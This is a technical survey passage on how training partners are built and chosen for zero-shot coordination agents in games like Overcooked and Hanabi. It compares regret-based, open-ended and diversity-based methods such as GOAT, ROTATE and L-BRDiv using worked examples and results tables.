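The cooperator may score badly because it handles a partner badly, or because nobody could do better with that partner. Cooperative regret separates the two cases. It is the best score anyone could reach with partner p, minus the score the cooperator reaches:

regret(c, p) = J(best response to p, p) − J(c, p)

Suppose the pool contains partners X, Y and Z, and someone then adds a saboteur that cooperates only with its own teammate.

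| Partner | Best possible score | Score with the cooperator | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Y | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saboteur | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Before the saboteur arrives, a program that looks for low scores picks Z. Every policy scores 0 with Z, so the cooperator can't learn which actions are better. A program that looks for high regret picks Y, with whom the cooperator can gain 8 points.

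If the pool includes the saboteur, the same program picks it. Regret rules out partners that can't succeed with anyone, but not partners that sabotage the task unless they receive the right handshake. Unless the cooperator happens to discover that handshake, it learns as little from the saboteur as from Z.

Regret is also harder to measure, because it requires estimating the best possible score with each partner. Villin and colleagues therefore developed their method for both criteria. For the low-score version, they assume the pool has no partners like Z, with whom every policy does equally well.

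Even then, low scores can mislead. In one experiment, the cooperator played three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The version that chose partners by low score trained almost entirely against a partner that always defected, and never learned how to respond to one that cooperated. Its largest regret with any training partner was 9.00, compared with 4.97 for the version that drew partners evenly and 3.79 for the version that chose them by regret.

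The results in a cooking game similar to Overcooked went the other way. Villin and colleagues built a training pool of ten policies with varied preferences, then built a test pool with the same program and a new seed. These are the average returns over two kitchens:

| | Low-score version | Regret version | Even draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pool, average | 267 | 232 | 210 |
| Training pool, worst case | 225 | 144 | 97 |
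| New pool, average | 196 | 172 | 151 |
| New pool, worst case | 66 | 65 | 34 |

The low-score version did better than the regret version in both averages and in the worst case on the training pool. Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates of the best possible scores were too rough, so the regret version was partly targeting errors in those estimates. The table also shows that the low-score version's worst-case score fell from 225 on the training pool to 66 on a new pool from the same program, so the guarantee offers little assurance about new partners.

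Sampling partners uniformly produced the lowest average on the training pool, even though it directly optimizes that average. In one kitchen, a cooperator trained this way made no progress in at least one pairing, so shifting practice toward neglected partners may have made learning easier. That would explain much of the gain without any benefit from optimizing for the worst case. With only three seeds, the size of each gap is uncertain.

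### Adding partners as the cooperator learns

Changing how partners are sampled from the pool can't help with a weakness that no partner in the pool exposes. Open-ended methods keep adding partners during training, choosing each one based on what the cooperator has learned so far.

*Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces COLE, a method that adds each new version of the cooperator itself to the population. COLE represents the population as a graph in which each node is a version and each edge is weighted by the score two versions earn together. In a simplified graph, each node keeps only the arrow to its best partner other than itself. If the newest version were the best partner for all the others, every other version's arrow would point to it.

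When Li and colleagues drew these graphs for MEP, they found that after a while many policies still did best with older partners rather than the newest ones. The average reward did not show these failures because it kept rising.

COLE repeats three steps. It plays the versions with one another to fill in the graph, calculates a weight for each, and trains the next version s to maximize

(weighted average score of s with the population) + α · J(s, s)

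where α sets the importance of self-play. Versions that cooperate poorly get larger weights. The calculation uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's earnings according to how much each member adds, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Suppose that a group's value is the sum of its members' scores with one another, and that the population has two versions that always go East and one that always goes West. Each East version adds 5 points on average and the West version adds nothing, so West gets the most practice.

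Ideally, the process ends with a version that all the others prefer. Li and colleagues prove that rating each version by the number of arrows pointing to it makes training converge to the optimal strategy.

COLE bases its weights on low scores, not regret, so a partner like Z would get the largest weight. This is less dangerous here because every member of the population has learned to cooperate with somebody. A more serious limitation is that the objective doesn't reward a new version for adopting an unfamiliar convention. In Li and colleagues' own Overcooked tests, COLE did better than fictitious co-play and MEP. In a later comparison over six tasks, described below, fictitious co-play scored higher than COLE in four.

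MACOP, the method of *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, creates partners that are not versions of the cooperator. It alternates between finding teammates that do well together but badly with the current cooperator and training the cooperator to work with them. It stops when it can no longer find an incompatible teammate, so the designer doesn't have to choose the population size in advance. However, a teammate that sabotages any partner who doesn't know its handshake also counts as incompatible, so MACOP may keep finding partners with new handshakes long after it has run out of useful conventions.

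### Searching a frozen generator

GOAT is meant to prevent this by limiting what the partners can do. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) freeze GAMMA's autoencoder, which was trained on games between MEP partners. A small network called the adversary chooses the codes from which the autoencoder generates partners. The adversary can select any partner the autoencoder can produce, but it can't train that partner to sabotage.

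Each update follows the same order:

1. The program draws a random code, and the adversary turns it into a new code z.
2. The generator uses z to play one game with a copy of itself and one with the cooperator.
3. The program calculates the difference between the two scores, J(p_z, p_z) − J(p_z, c), as an estimate of regret.
4. The adversary learns to increase this difference, and the cooperator learns to reduce it.

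A penalty and fixed limits keep the adversary's codes within the generator's usual range. The published procedure repeats these steps until training converges. In practice, each cooperator trained for 100 million steps of play.

During training, the adversary concentrated on one region of codes for a while, then moved to another, presumably because the cooperator had learned to handle the first. When Chaudhary and colleagues changed the adversary's objective from high regret to low scores, it mostly stayed in one region. One of the partners it found there stood still in a corner, so the frozen generator could still produce useless partners, and the regret objective was needed to avoid them. The cooperator trained with the low-score adversary also did worse with a human proxy.

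The calculation in step 3 can underestimate regret, because a partner's best teammate isn't always a copy of itself. For example, a cook that only loads pots scores 0 with its own copy, since neither serves. If it scores 100 with the cooperator and could score 200 with an ideal teammate, the true regret is 100, but GOAT's estimate is −100. The adversary would avoid this cook even though the cooperator could still learn a lot from it.

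Forty people recruited online played Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter with GOAT and five other agents. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38 percent higher than GAMMA, the best earlier method. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from that of GAMMA (p = 0.35) or MEP without a generator (p = 1.0). Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there.

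The gain in the harder kitchen is large, but the statistics overstate its certainty. The study reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for the comparison with CoMeDi there, which is hardly possible with one score from each of 40 people. The test probably treated many measurements from the same person as independent. People also found GOAT about as frustrating as the other agents.

### Rewarding competence after things go wrong

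Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, let the program train entirely new partners and rely on the objective to keep them competent. An obvious first attempt adds a reward for the partner's best possible score:

regret + λ · (best possible score)

In the earlier example, X then scores 2 + 20λ, Y scores 8 + 10λ and the saboteur scores 20 + 20λ. The saboteur scores highest for every value of λ, because it plays perfectly with its own teammate. A large λ also favors easy partners. When λ is above 0.6, X scores higher than Y, although the cooperator has almost nothing left to learn from X.

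Wang and colleagues point out that a saboteur is competent only until it recognizes an outsider, because no teammate could earn anything with it after that. ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from every state the partner visits in training, not just from the start of a game.

Let V(s, b) be the score that partner p and its best response b can still earn from state s, and V(s, c) the score that p can still earn with the cooperator. The partner maximizes

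E_c[V(s, b) − V(s, c)] + E_b[V(s, b) − V(s, c)] + λ₁ · E_c[V(s, b)] + λ₂ · E_b[V(s, b)]

where E_c averages over states from games with the cooperator and E_b over states from games with the best response.

Suppose the cooperator in the meeting game always goes East. One possible partner always goes West. Another starts at North as a handshake, then goes East if its teammate also started at North and stays home otherwise. The values in the table are averages over the states at the start of the ten rounds, with all λ weights set to 1.

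| Partner | Regret plus competence, from the start only | ROTATE's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Always East | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 + 5.5 + 5.5 = 11 |
| Always West | 10 + 10 = 20 | 5.5 + 5.5 + 5.5 + 5.5 = 22 |
| Handshake at North, then East | 10 + 10 = 20 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 5.5 = 8.5 |

Measured from the start of the game, the saboteur looks as useful as the partner with a new convention. Under ROTATE's objective, it scores below a partner that repeats what the cooperator already does. Even an ideal teammate earns nothing in the nine rounds after a failed handshake, so the saboteur gets no credit for regret or competence in those rounds.

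Wang and colleagues prove that any partner that maximizes this objective has a minimum level of competence, which rises with the λ weights. The guarantee covers the average over visited states, so it allows the partner to fail in some of them. It also assumes that training finds a partner that maximizes the objective, which may not happen with a neural network.

CoMeDi's mixed-play has a similar purpose, but it starts from situations that a random mixture of two policies produces. ROTATE starts from situations that the cooperator itself reaches. In each round, the program:

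1. freezes the cooperator and trains a new partner together with its best response, both from scratch;
2. lets the best response take over from states reached with the cooperator, and the cooperator take over from states reached with the best response;
3. adds the finished partner to a buffer of all earlier partners;
4. trains the cooperator with partners drawn evenly from the buffer.

The program stops after a fixed number of rounds. Step 4 uses even draws because some regret can't be removed. For example, if two partners always go to different points, no cooperator can guess both first moves correctly. A program that always drew the partner with the highest regret could get stuck drawing such partners.

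### ROTATE's results

Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods in Level-Based Foraging and the five standard Overcooked kitchens, giving each method the same amount of play. One of the six repeatedly trained a new partner to minimize the cooperator's score. For each task they assembled 9 to 13 test partners, some from ordinary training with different seeds and rewards, some from BRDiv and some written by hand. The table shows the percentage of food collected in the foraging game and the average return in each kitchen.

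| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious co-play | COLE | Partners that minimize the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 129.0 | 127.1 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 181.6 | 172.7 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 78.3 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
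| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 83.1 | 77.7 | 36.3 |

ROTATE came first in five of the six tasks, although its lead over CoMeDi in the last two kitchens was too small to be certain. The last column helps explain why Villin and colleagues got such good results from low scores. Their program had to choose among ten partners that could already cook. A program that creates partners can make them completely useless, and the cooperator then learns very little in tasks where the players need each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can make soup alone, so practice with an obstructive partner does no harm and may even help.

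A small game with a sabotage button tested the objective more directly. In each of five rounds, two players scored a point for matching, but either could press the button to end the game with a one-point penalty. Partners that maximized regret only from the start of the game were almost certain to press the button in over a third of possible situations. ROTATE's partners almost never pressed it. When a competence reward with λ = 5 was added to the simpler objective, the average probability of sabotage was still 21 percent.

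The difference was less clear in the six main tasks. The simpler objective with a competence reward came closer to ROTATE in four of them, so in most of these games a plain competence reward may already discourage most of the possible sabotage.

Training partners that are too competent can also hurt the cooperator's performance. In Counter Circuit, raising the λ weights made the training partners easier to work with, but the cooperator did best with unfamiliar partners at intermediate values. In Level-Based Foraging, higher weights were better throughout. A designer therefore has to tune the weights for each game.

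The estimates of regret were also rough. For one of five partners from Counter Circuit, a best response trained separately for twice as long scored 137, compared with 113 for the one ROTATE used. That 24-point difference is large, given that the largest regret in a round was typically 25 to 50 points. Averaged over the five partners, however, the longer training made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE with human proxies, not with people. It had the highest average in only two of the five kitchens, and CoMeDi scored slightly higher in Cramped Room and Counter Circuit. ROTATE was more consistent, however. Its lowest score was 0.61 of what the proxy scored with a copy of itself, whereas CoMeDi fell to 0.43 in Asymmetric Advantages.

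### The partners that GOAT and ROTATE leave out

GOAT can only find conventions that its generator learned from the recorded population, so, like GAMMA, it can't produce partners who cook tomatoes if that population has none. Freezing the generator prevents partners from learning new handshakes, but they can still imitate handshakes and other bad habits already in the recordings.

ROTATE has no such limit on conventions because it trains each partner from scratch. In Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues found seven distinct ways of playing among its partners, including cooks that passed onions over the counter, cooks that received them and cooks that worked alone, and saw no blocking or hoarding. But the competence reward works against partners with little skill, like the half-trained ones that helped so much in fictitious co-play. It also penalizes partners that become uncooperative for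 a good reason. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that stops for safety when someone comes too close. In a narrow kitchen nobody can then finish a dish, so the objective penalizes the robot as it would a saboteur.

People can behave like that robot, for example by giving up after a teammate ruins two soups. ROTATE's partners generally can't react to earlier events like this, because they choose their actions from the current state alone, as HSP's lemma also assumes. GOAT's generator takes past moves into account and could produce such a partner if the recordings contained one. Wang and colleagues did not include GOAT in their comparison, so it remains unclear whether ROTATE's reliance on the current state or GOAT's reliance on recordings limits a cooperator more.

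## Whether diversity measures identify the partners that matter

Every method so far builds or chooses its partners using a score, such as the variety of their actions, their returns with one another or the cooperator's regret. A population can have a high score and still lack a partner that the cooperator needs. To judge these measures, it helps to know what a complete population would contain.

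In their paper on minimum coverage sets, Rahman and colleagues begin with the policies the cooperator needs. They call a set of policies a coverage set if it includes at least one best response to every possible partner. A coverage set is minimum if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. For each policy in the minimum set, the designer then needs one training partner to which that policy is a best response.

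### When two partners need only one response

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, call two partners strategically equivalent if exactly the same policies are best responses to both. A driver, for example, needs to know which side of the road other people drive on, but not where they are going. In one of their examples, the cooperator picks A or B, its partner picks C, D or E, and both receive the number where the two cross:

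| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A partner that always picks C and one that always picks E never take the same action, so measures like those of TrajeDi and MEP rate them as completely different. But A is the best response to both, and to any mixture of C and E, so the cooperator needs to train with only one of them.

Nearly identical partners can also need different responses. If one partner picks D 49 percent of the time and another 51 percent, the best response is A to the first and B to the second. The wrong choice loses only 0.02 points on average here, but the loss can be much larger in a longer task. Suppose two cooks act alike in 95 of every 100 steps, and in the other five, one serves the soup while the other stands still. The cook who serves needs a teammate who loads the next pot, and the other cook needs a teammate who serves. A measure that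 averages differences over all steps would rate these two cooks as nearly identical.

Complete coverage is a demanding standard, though. In the ten-round meeting game, no policy can be a best response to two different fixed itineraries, because in the round where they first differ it would have to go to two places after the same history. A minimum coverage set therefore contains more than a million policies, at least one for each itinerary. Yet a cooperator that trains with only four partners and learns to copy them earns at least 9 points with anyone who stays in one place. Under the definition, any response short of the best is a gap, no matter how few points it loses.

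Coverage also doesn't guarantee that the cooperator will choose the right response. Rahman and colleagues assume that the cooperator can accurately infer which partner it has. Suppose it trains with four partners, each of which always goes to its own point. This population covers the response "always West," which is also a best response to a partner that starts at West and then copies its teammate's last move. But a cooperator that starts at East and then copies its teammate's last move never scores with that partner.

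### A higher score for a worse population

LIPO and BRDiv penalize compatibility so that a population won't fill up with partners that share a best response. Rahman and colleagues show that this penalty can still favor the wrong population. In their game Weighted Cooperative Reaching, two agents each walk to one of four corners, and the reward depends on where both end up:

| | Corner A | Corner B | Corner C | Corner D |
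|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Corner B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Corner C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Corner D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response is always to go to the partner's corner, which yields 10 or 8, while the best alternative yields 6. A minimum coverage set therefore needs all four corners. Rahman and colleagues compare a population that covers all four with one that has two copies each of A and B. Their version of LIPO scores a population by the total return of trained pairs minus a penalty weight, *a*, times the total return of mismatched pairs.

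| Population | Trained pairs | Mismatched pairs | LIPO score | BRDiv score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 36 | 48 | 36 − 48a | 36 + 120a |
| A, A, B, B | 40 | 40 | 40 − 40a | 40 + 160a |

The population that misses two corners scores higher than the covering population by 4 + 8a under LIPO and by 4 + 40a under BRDiv, so it ranks first under both methods at any positive weight. Corners C and D are at a disadvantage because they give lower rewards than A and B and are partly compatible with them. Missing them does moderate harm to the cooperator. If it has learned only A and B, it gets a reward of 6 with a partner at C when it could get 8.

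For LIPO, the proof depends on how the objective counts compatibility. In the version that Charakorn and colleagues published, each pair is penalized only for its most compatible rival. The covering population then scores 36 − 24a and the other population still scores 40 − 40a, so any weight above 0.25 favors the covering population. Even then, a single pair at C would gain by switching to A unless the weight were above 0.5. But Rahman and colleagues chose 0.25 for LIPO in this game, and found that larger weights generally produced partners that played badly even with their own teammates.

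### Replacing the penalty with constraints

L-BRDiv, the method that Rahman and colleagues propose instead, replaces the fixed penalty with a set of conditions. As in BRDiv, let C(j, k) be the return of partner pⱼ with bₖ, the response that learns alongside partner k. L-BRDiv maximizes

C(1, 1) + C(2, 2) + … + C(K, K)

subject to two conditions for every j and k that differ:

C(j, k) + τ ≤ C(j, j)

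C(k, j) + τ ≤ C(j, j)

where τ is a small margin. The first condition means that no other response does as well with partner j as bⱼ does. The second means that bⱼ does better with partner j than with any other partner.

In Weighted Cooperative Reaching, the covering population meets these conditions for any margin up to 2, because each trained pair earns at least 8 and each mismatched pair at most 6. The population with duplicates fails for any positive margin, because its mismatched copies also earn 10. Once two policies are incompatible enough, making them less compatible brings no further reward, so C and D are no longer penalized for being partly compatible with A and B.

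Training cannot enforce such conditions directly, so L-BRDiv gives each one a Lagrange multiplier, a weight of zero or more that the program adjusts as it trains. With multipliers α and β for the two conditions, the program uses the total

Σⱼ C(j, j) + Σ [αⱼₖ · (C(j, j) − τ − C(j, k)) + βⱼₖ · (C(j, j) − τ − C(k, j))]

where the second sum runs over all j and k that differ. The policies learn to raise this total, and the multipliers move to lower it. While two policies violate a condition, the expression in its parentheses is negative, so its multiplier grows and the penalty on that pairing gets heavier. After the policies have moved apart, the expression turns positive and the multiplier shrinks. By the end of training, all the multipliers had fallen to zero. BRDiv corresponds to keeping every multiplier fixed at the same value.

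Rahman and colleagues compared L-BRDiv with BRDiv and LIPO in four small games, using four seeds for each:

| Game | Partners per population | Best responses that L-BRDiv found | Cooperator's return compared with BRDiv and LIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game with three actions | 3 | All 3 | Significantly higher |
| Cooperative Reaching | 4 | All 4 | Slightly below BRDiv |
| Weighted Cooperative Reaching | 4 | All 4 | Significantly higher |
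| Level-Based Foraging | 6 | 5 of 6 in three runs, 4 in the other | Significantly higher |

BRDiv and LIPO found only two of the three responses in the matrix game, and neither found all four corners in Weighted Cooperative Reaching. In the ordinary reaching game, where mismatched pairs earn nothing, all three methods found every corner.

These games favored L-BRDiv. The designer has to choose the number of partners beforehand, and here the researchers could count the obvious conventions and match that number, which is much harder in a kitchen. The researchers also removed information about teammates from what the agents observed, so partners couldn't learn handshakes, and the cooperator had to identify its partner from the rewards of earlier episodes. L-BRDiv itself has no protection against self-sabotage. The designer doesn't have to tune a penalty weight, but the margin τ still ranged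 from 0.1 to 1 across the four games.

The second condition can also exclude a partner that coverage requires. Suppose one cook is skilled and another stands idle:

| Partner | Response that shares the work | Response that does everything alone |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled cook | 120 | 100 |
| Idle cook | 20 | 60 |

The two cooks have different best-response policies, so a coverage set needs both policies. But the policy that works alone earns 100 with the skilled cook and only 60 with the idle one, which violates the second condition. L-BRDiv therefore discourages the kind of weak partners that fictitious co-play deliberately includes.

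### Filling a map of behaviors

Designers can also decide which differences matter and search for a competent partner with each combination of them. This approach, called quality-diversity search, is older than most of the methods above. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) used the MAP-Elites algorithm to build a pool of partners that varied in communicativeness and risk aversion. Communicativeness was how often an agent gave a hint when one was available, and risk aversion was the average probability, given what the agent knew, that the cards it played were playable.

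They divided each dimension into 20 intervals, which gave a map of 400 cells. Each agent was a list of 15 rules, such as "discard your oldest card," and used the first rule that applied. The program repeatedly did the following:

1. It created a new agent by changing some of an existing agent's rules, sometimes after mixing in rules from a second agent.
2. It had the new agent play 100 games with its own copy, then calculated its average score and its place on the map.
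3. It kept the agent if its cell was empty or if it scored higher than the agent already there.

After a million candidates, 326 of the 400 cells contained an agent that scored above zero. The best scored 20.51 points out of 25, and the average was 8.20.

The researchers then paired all 326 agents with one another and recorded each agent's best partner. Only 51 agents were the best partner for at least one agent, and eight of those were together the best partners for 189 agents, more than half the pool. A cooperator restricted to policies from this pool would therefore need at most 51 of them to respond to all 326 partners. It would probably need fewer, because chance can determine which of two almost equally good partners is recorded as the best.

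Two further runs of the search also suggested that many differences are harmless. Agents from the same cell in different runs chose the same action in only 58 percent of situations, but they averaged 8.07 points together, about the same as the 8.10 they averaged with copies of themselves.

Some agents did need unusual responses, including ten with low risk aversion that did best with partners that rarely gave hints. Canaan and colleagues suspect that these agents tended to play cards they knew to be unplayable, so a teammate could help by withholding information. A coverage set has to include a response even to partners like these. In their earlier work on BRDiv, Rahman and colleagues set a more practical limit by considering only test partners with whom some policy can score above a threshold that an expert chooses.

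A map like this could also help a cooperator recognize its partner. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, built three new pools of about 310 agents each. They replaced risk aversion with the amount an agent knew about the cards it played, which its partner can also observe. For every cell, they looked up which agent in the pool played best with the agent there. They then tested three cooperators:

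| Cooperator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Knows its partner's cell and uses the best response from the pool | 12.72 |
| Always uses the policy with the best average score | 12.04 |
| Estimates its partner's cell during play | 10.35 |

Knowing the partner's cell raised the score by only about 0.7 points, and estimating the cell worked less well than ignoring it. In one pool that the researchers checked, the estimates were off by an average of 0.11 for communicativeness and 0.27 for card knowledge, and a cell is only 0.05 wide.

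Canaan and colleagues think this happened because an agent's behavior depends on its teammate. For example, an agent that plays any card it considers likely enough to be playable will know more or less about its cards depending on its teammate's hints. The map recorded how agents behaved with copies of themselves, so an agent's cell described the pair and not just the agent.

### The most varied population and the worst cooperator

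Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested the link between diversity and cooperation directly in a short paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They ran a quality-diversity search in six Overcooked kitchens, sorting teams by the number of onions picked up, dishes picked up and ingredients put into pots. Dividing each count into ten intervals gave a map of 1,000 cells. The search evaluated 25,000 candidate teams and kept the highest-scoring team in each cell it reached.

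For comparison, the researchers used populations of 36 agents from fictitious co-play, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP. They trained a cooperator with each of the five populations, using three seeds, and tested it with unfamiliar partners from the ZSC-Eval benchmark. They measured the diversity of each population in three ways:

- Skill variance is the variance of the teams' average returns.
- Event dispersion measures how widely the teams' counts of completed subtasks spread out. It equals Σ ln(λᵢ + 0.000001), where λ₁ to λ₅ are the variances of the counts along the five directions in which they vary most.
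- Joint dispersion is the same calculation with the teams' returns included among the counts.

The table shows averages over the six kitchens. Values in the partner-modeling column are high if the cooperator does worse after its partner changes mid-episode.

| Population | Score with new partners | Partner modeling | Skill variance | Event dispersion | Joint dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
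| HSP | 0.51 | 32.81 | 14.32 | 8.61 | 9.22 |
| MEP | 0.47 | 9.82 | 16.97 | 6.65 | 7.50 |
| TrajeDi | 0.46 | 6.59 | 16.24 | 7.24 | 7.99 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.38 | 11.84 | 16.36 | 7.46 | 8.20 |
| Quality-diversity search | 0.24 | −8.55 | 4.77 | 10.34 | 10.72 |

The quality-diversity population had the highest event and joint dispersion, but its cooperator scored lowest. Across the five populations, the rank correlation with the cooperator's score was 0.3 for skill variance and −0.4 for both dispersion measures, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

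Five populations are too few for a reliable correlation. Removing the quality-diversity population changes the correlation for skill variance from 0.3 to −0.4 and the one for event dispersion from −0.4 to 0.2. The one clear failure is stronger evidence than these correlations. The population that varied most in its subtasks produced a cooperator with less than half of HSP's score.

The experiment cannot show that the variety itself did the damage, because this population also differed from the others in several ways:

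- Its teams varied least in skill. The other populations included policies from different stages of training.
- All its agents started from the same trained network, and the search changed only the last layer. They may have shared habits that the three counts did not capture.
- A large archive leaves less practice with each partner. Every cooperator trained for 50 million steps, which is about 1.4 million for each of 36 partners but only 50,000 for each of 1,000.

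The choice of counts also matters, because it can separate partners who need the same kind of teammate. Cooks who load six and nine onions are in different cells, but both may only need a teammate who serves. HSP also had an advantage with the test partners, because the benchmark creates them with randomly weighted event rewards, much as HSP does.

### Measuring what the cooperator has learned

To measure partner modeling, Hedayatian and colleagues paired the cooperator with one training partner for the first half of an episode and another for the second half. They subtracted the score in this episode from the cooperator's score when the first partner stayed throughout, then averaged the difference over all pairs of partners. The switch should lower the score of a cooperator that has adjusted to its first partner and hardly affect one that treats all partners alike.

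This measure had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the cooperator's score, higher than any of the diversity measures. With only five populations, though, a random ordering would reach 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. Without the quality-diversity population, the correlation falls to 0.4. That population's cooperator did slightly better after a switch, and Hedayatian and colleagues suspect that it had learned to play the same way with every partner. Switching may also have helped because it can give a team that had only loaders or only servers one of each.

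A large drop after a switch can also be a sign of rigidity. In the meeting game, a cooperator that never revises its first guess about its partner loses more from a switch than one that keeps copying its partner, although the two do equally well with steady partners. The more rigid cooperator would therefore score higher on the measure.

A designer also can't use the measure to choose a population in advance, because calculating it requires a trained cooperator. Hedayatian and colleagues suggest using the measure as a training target for the cooperator, and developing a version that doesn't require a trained cooperator for use in building populations.

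### How far the counterexample reaches

The experiment covers one game, with few seeds and behavior counts that the researchers chose by hand, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a more diverse population always produces a better cooperator. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* reports similar evidence from Hanabi. A diversity term improved coordination with new partners, but raising its weight to 10 did not increase diversity further and made the partners worse at playing with copies of themselves.

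Despite these two results, differences in partners' descriptions or event counts can be useful when they happen to bring in partners that need new responses from the cooperator. In the PopGen experiments of Teiletche and colleagues, the diversity of the partners' descriptions and the cooperator's score rose together until the population had four distinct partners.

Hedayatian and colleagues also tested no measure based on compatibility, such as the BRDiv score. Rahman and colleagues found that maximizing this score produced better cooperators than maximizing differences in actions or trajectories, at least when the test partners were close to optimal. Calculating the BRDiv score for the five Overcooked populations would test whether compatibility is a better guide than event counts in a game where partners also differ in skill.

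## How results change with the population and the test partners

Comparisons between methods of building partners often vary something besides the method, such as the number of partners. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* introduces ScaPT, which puts a whole population into one network. The partners share most of the network and each has only a small separate output module, so an extra partner takes up little memory. In a test on five-player Hanabi with a fixed memory limit, ScaPT had room for eight partners, while TrajeDi and MEP, which store practice games separately for each partner, had room for only one. With unfamiliar partners, ScaPT's cooperator averaged 11.4 points, MEP's 6.7 and TrajeDi's 4.2.

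The researchers also rebuilt MEP and TrajeDi inside the shared network and gave every method eight partners. ScaPT again averaged 11.4, but MEP now reached 10.5 and TrajeDi 9.9. ScaPT's lead over MEP shrank from 4.7 points to 0.9, which is less than the uncertainty in either score. Most of the original lead therefore came from the number of partners rather than from how ScaPT makes them differ.

### How many partners

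The same study varied the population size in five-player Hanabi. The test partners were 40 agents from four kinds of ordinary self-play.

| Training partners | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

With only four seeds and uncertainties of up to 1.8 points, any one of the drops at 15 partners could be due to chance. But scores fell for all three methods, and they also fell when the researchers paired cooperators from separate runs of the same method. The paper suggests that each method has its own best population size. A simpler explanation may be that every model trained for the same number of epochs, so a cooperator got about half as much practice with each of 15 partners as with each of eight.

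ZSC-Eval, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, compares methods in nine Overcooked kitchens. Fictitious co-play, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP each had pools of 12, 24 and 36 partners, while COLE, which adds versions of the cooperator as it trains, had pools of 25, 50 and 75. The methods generally did better with larger pools, but the gain was clear only in kitchens with several recipes. Fictitious co-play did not improve when its pool grew from 24 to 36 partners, nor did COLE when its pool grew from 50 to 75. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by McKee, Leibo and colleagues for the point that larger populations can be more diverse, but explain that these two methods have no explicit mechanism for making partners diverse, so a larger pool need not be more varied.

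Cooperators trained for 50 million steps with 12 partners, 80 million with 24 and 100 million with 36, so training per partner fell from 4.2 million steps to 2.8 million. Fictitious co-play's plateau could mean that the extra partners behaved like those already in the pool or that the cooperator had too little time with each one. MEP, TrajeDi and HSP trained on the same schedule, and Wang and colleagues don't report a plateau for them, which favors the first explanation. But Strouse and colleagues, who trained their cooperators for a billion steps, found that going from 24 to 48 policies added about one delivery with a human proxy, so fictitious co-play may not always plateau.

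A cooperator's gain from a large pool also depends on how it uses the pool. Ni and colleagues trained cooperators with 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit and tested them with 25 others. A single cooperator improved as the pool grew, but a team of specialists, one for each group of similar partners, improved more. The program chooses a specialist using networks that predict which of 44 high-level actions, such as taking an onion from the pile, the partner intends. One network learns from recordings of the whole pool, and each of the others learns from one group. During play, the program adds up the differences between each group network's predictions and those of the whole-pool network, then uses the specialist for the group with the smallest total.

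That curve probably overstates how much a large pool would help an agent cooperate with people, because the training and test partners both came from self-play with randomly shaped rewards. A larger training pool naturally covers more of the behavior that this method produces. The pool size at which gains level off also depends on the game. Gains leveled off at four partners in PopGen's kitchen, which has only a few jobs to divide.

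### Changing the partners without adding any

Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PECAN*, kept the population as large as MEP's but mixed its members. In each round of training, the program creates a partner whose action probabilities are a weighted average,

p(a) = w₁ · p₁(a) + … + w_K · p_K(a)

with new random weights that add up to 1. It mixes only policies from the same stage of training. Mixtures across stages tended to fall into two clumps, while mixtures within a stage were more varied. A classifier also estimates the partner's skill level from earlier games and passes the estimate to the cooperator.

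When paired with a human proxy, PECAN scored higher than MEP and four other methods in all five standard kitchens. But when Lou and colleagues removed either the partner mixing or the skill estimate, the cooperator did no better than MEP. So mixed partners helped only when the cooperator also had an estimate of its partner's skill.

Averaging partners can't produce an action that none of them takes, but in a kitchen with two pots, averaging a cook who uses the left pot with one who uses the right gives a cook who uses both. This may explain a difference that Lou and colleagues saw when people played Asymmetric Advantages with the agents. The MEP agent took 89 percent of its soups from one pot and delivered 6.75 soups on average, while the PECAN agent took 57 percent from that pot and delivered 12.25.

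Increasing the weight on diversity helps only up to a point. The Hanabi experiment from the previous section used ScaPT. When one partner chooses an action, ScaPT's diversity term lowers the value that the other partners assign to that action in the same situation. With the term's weight at 0, all the partners soon learned to act alike, and the cooperator did well in training but poorly with unfamiliar partners. A heavy weight lowered the partners' skill without making them more different.

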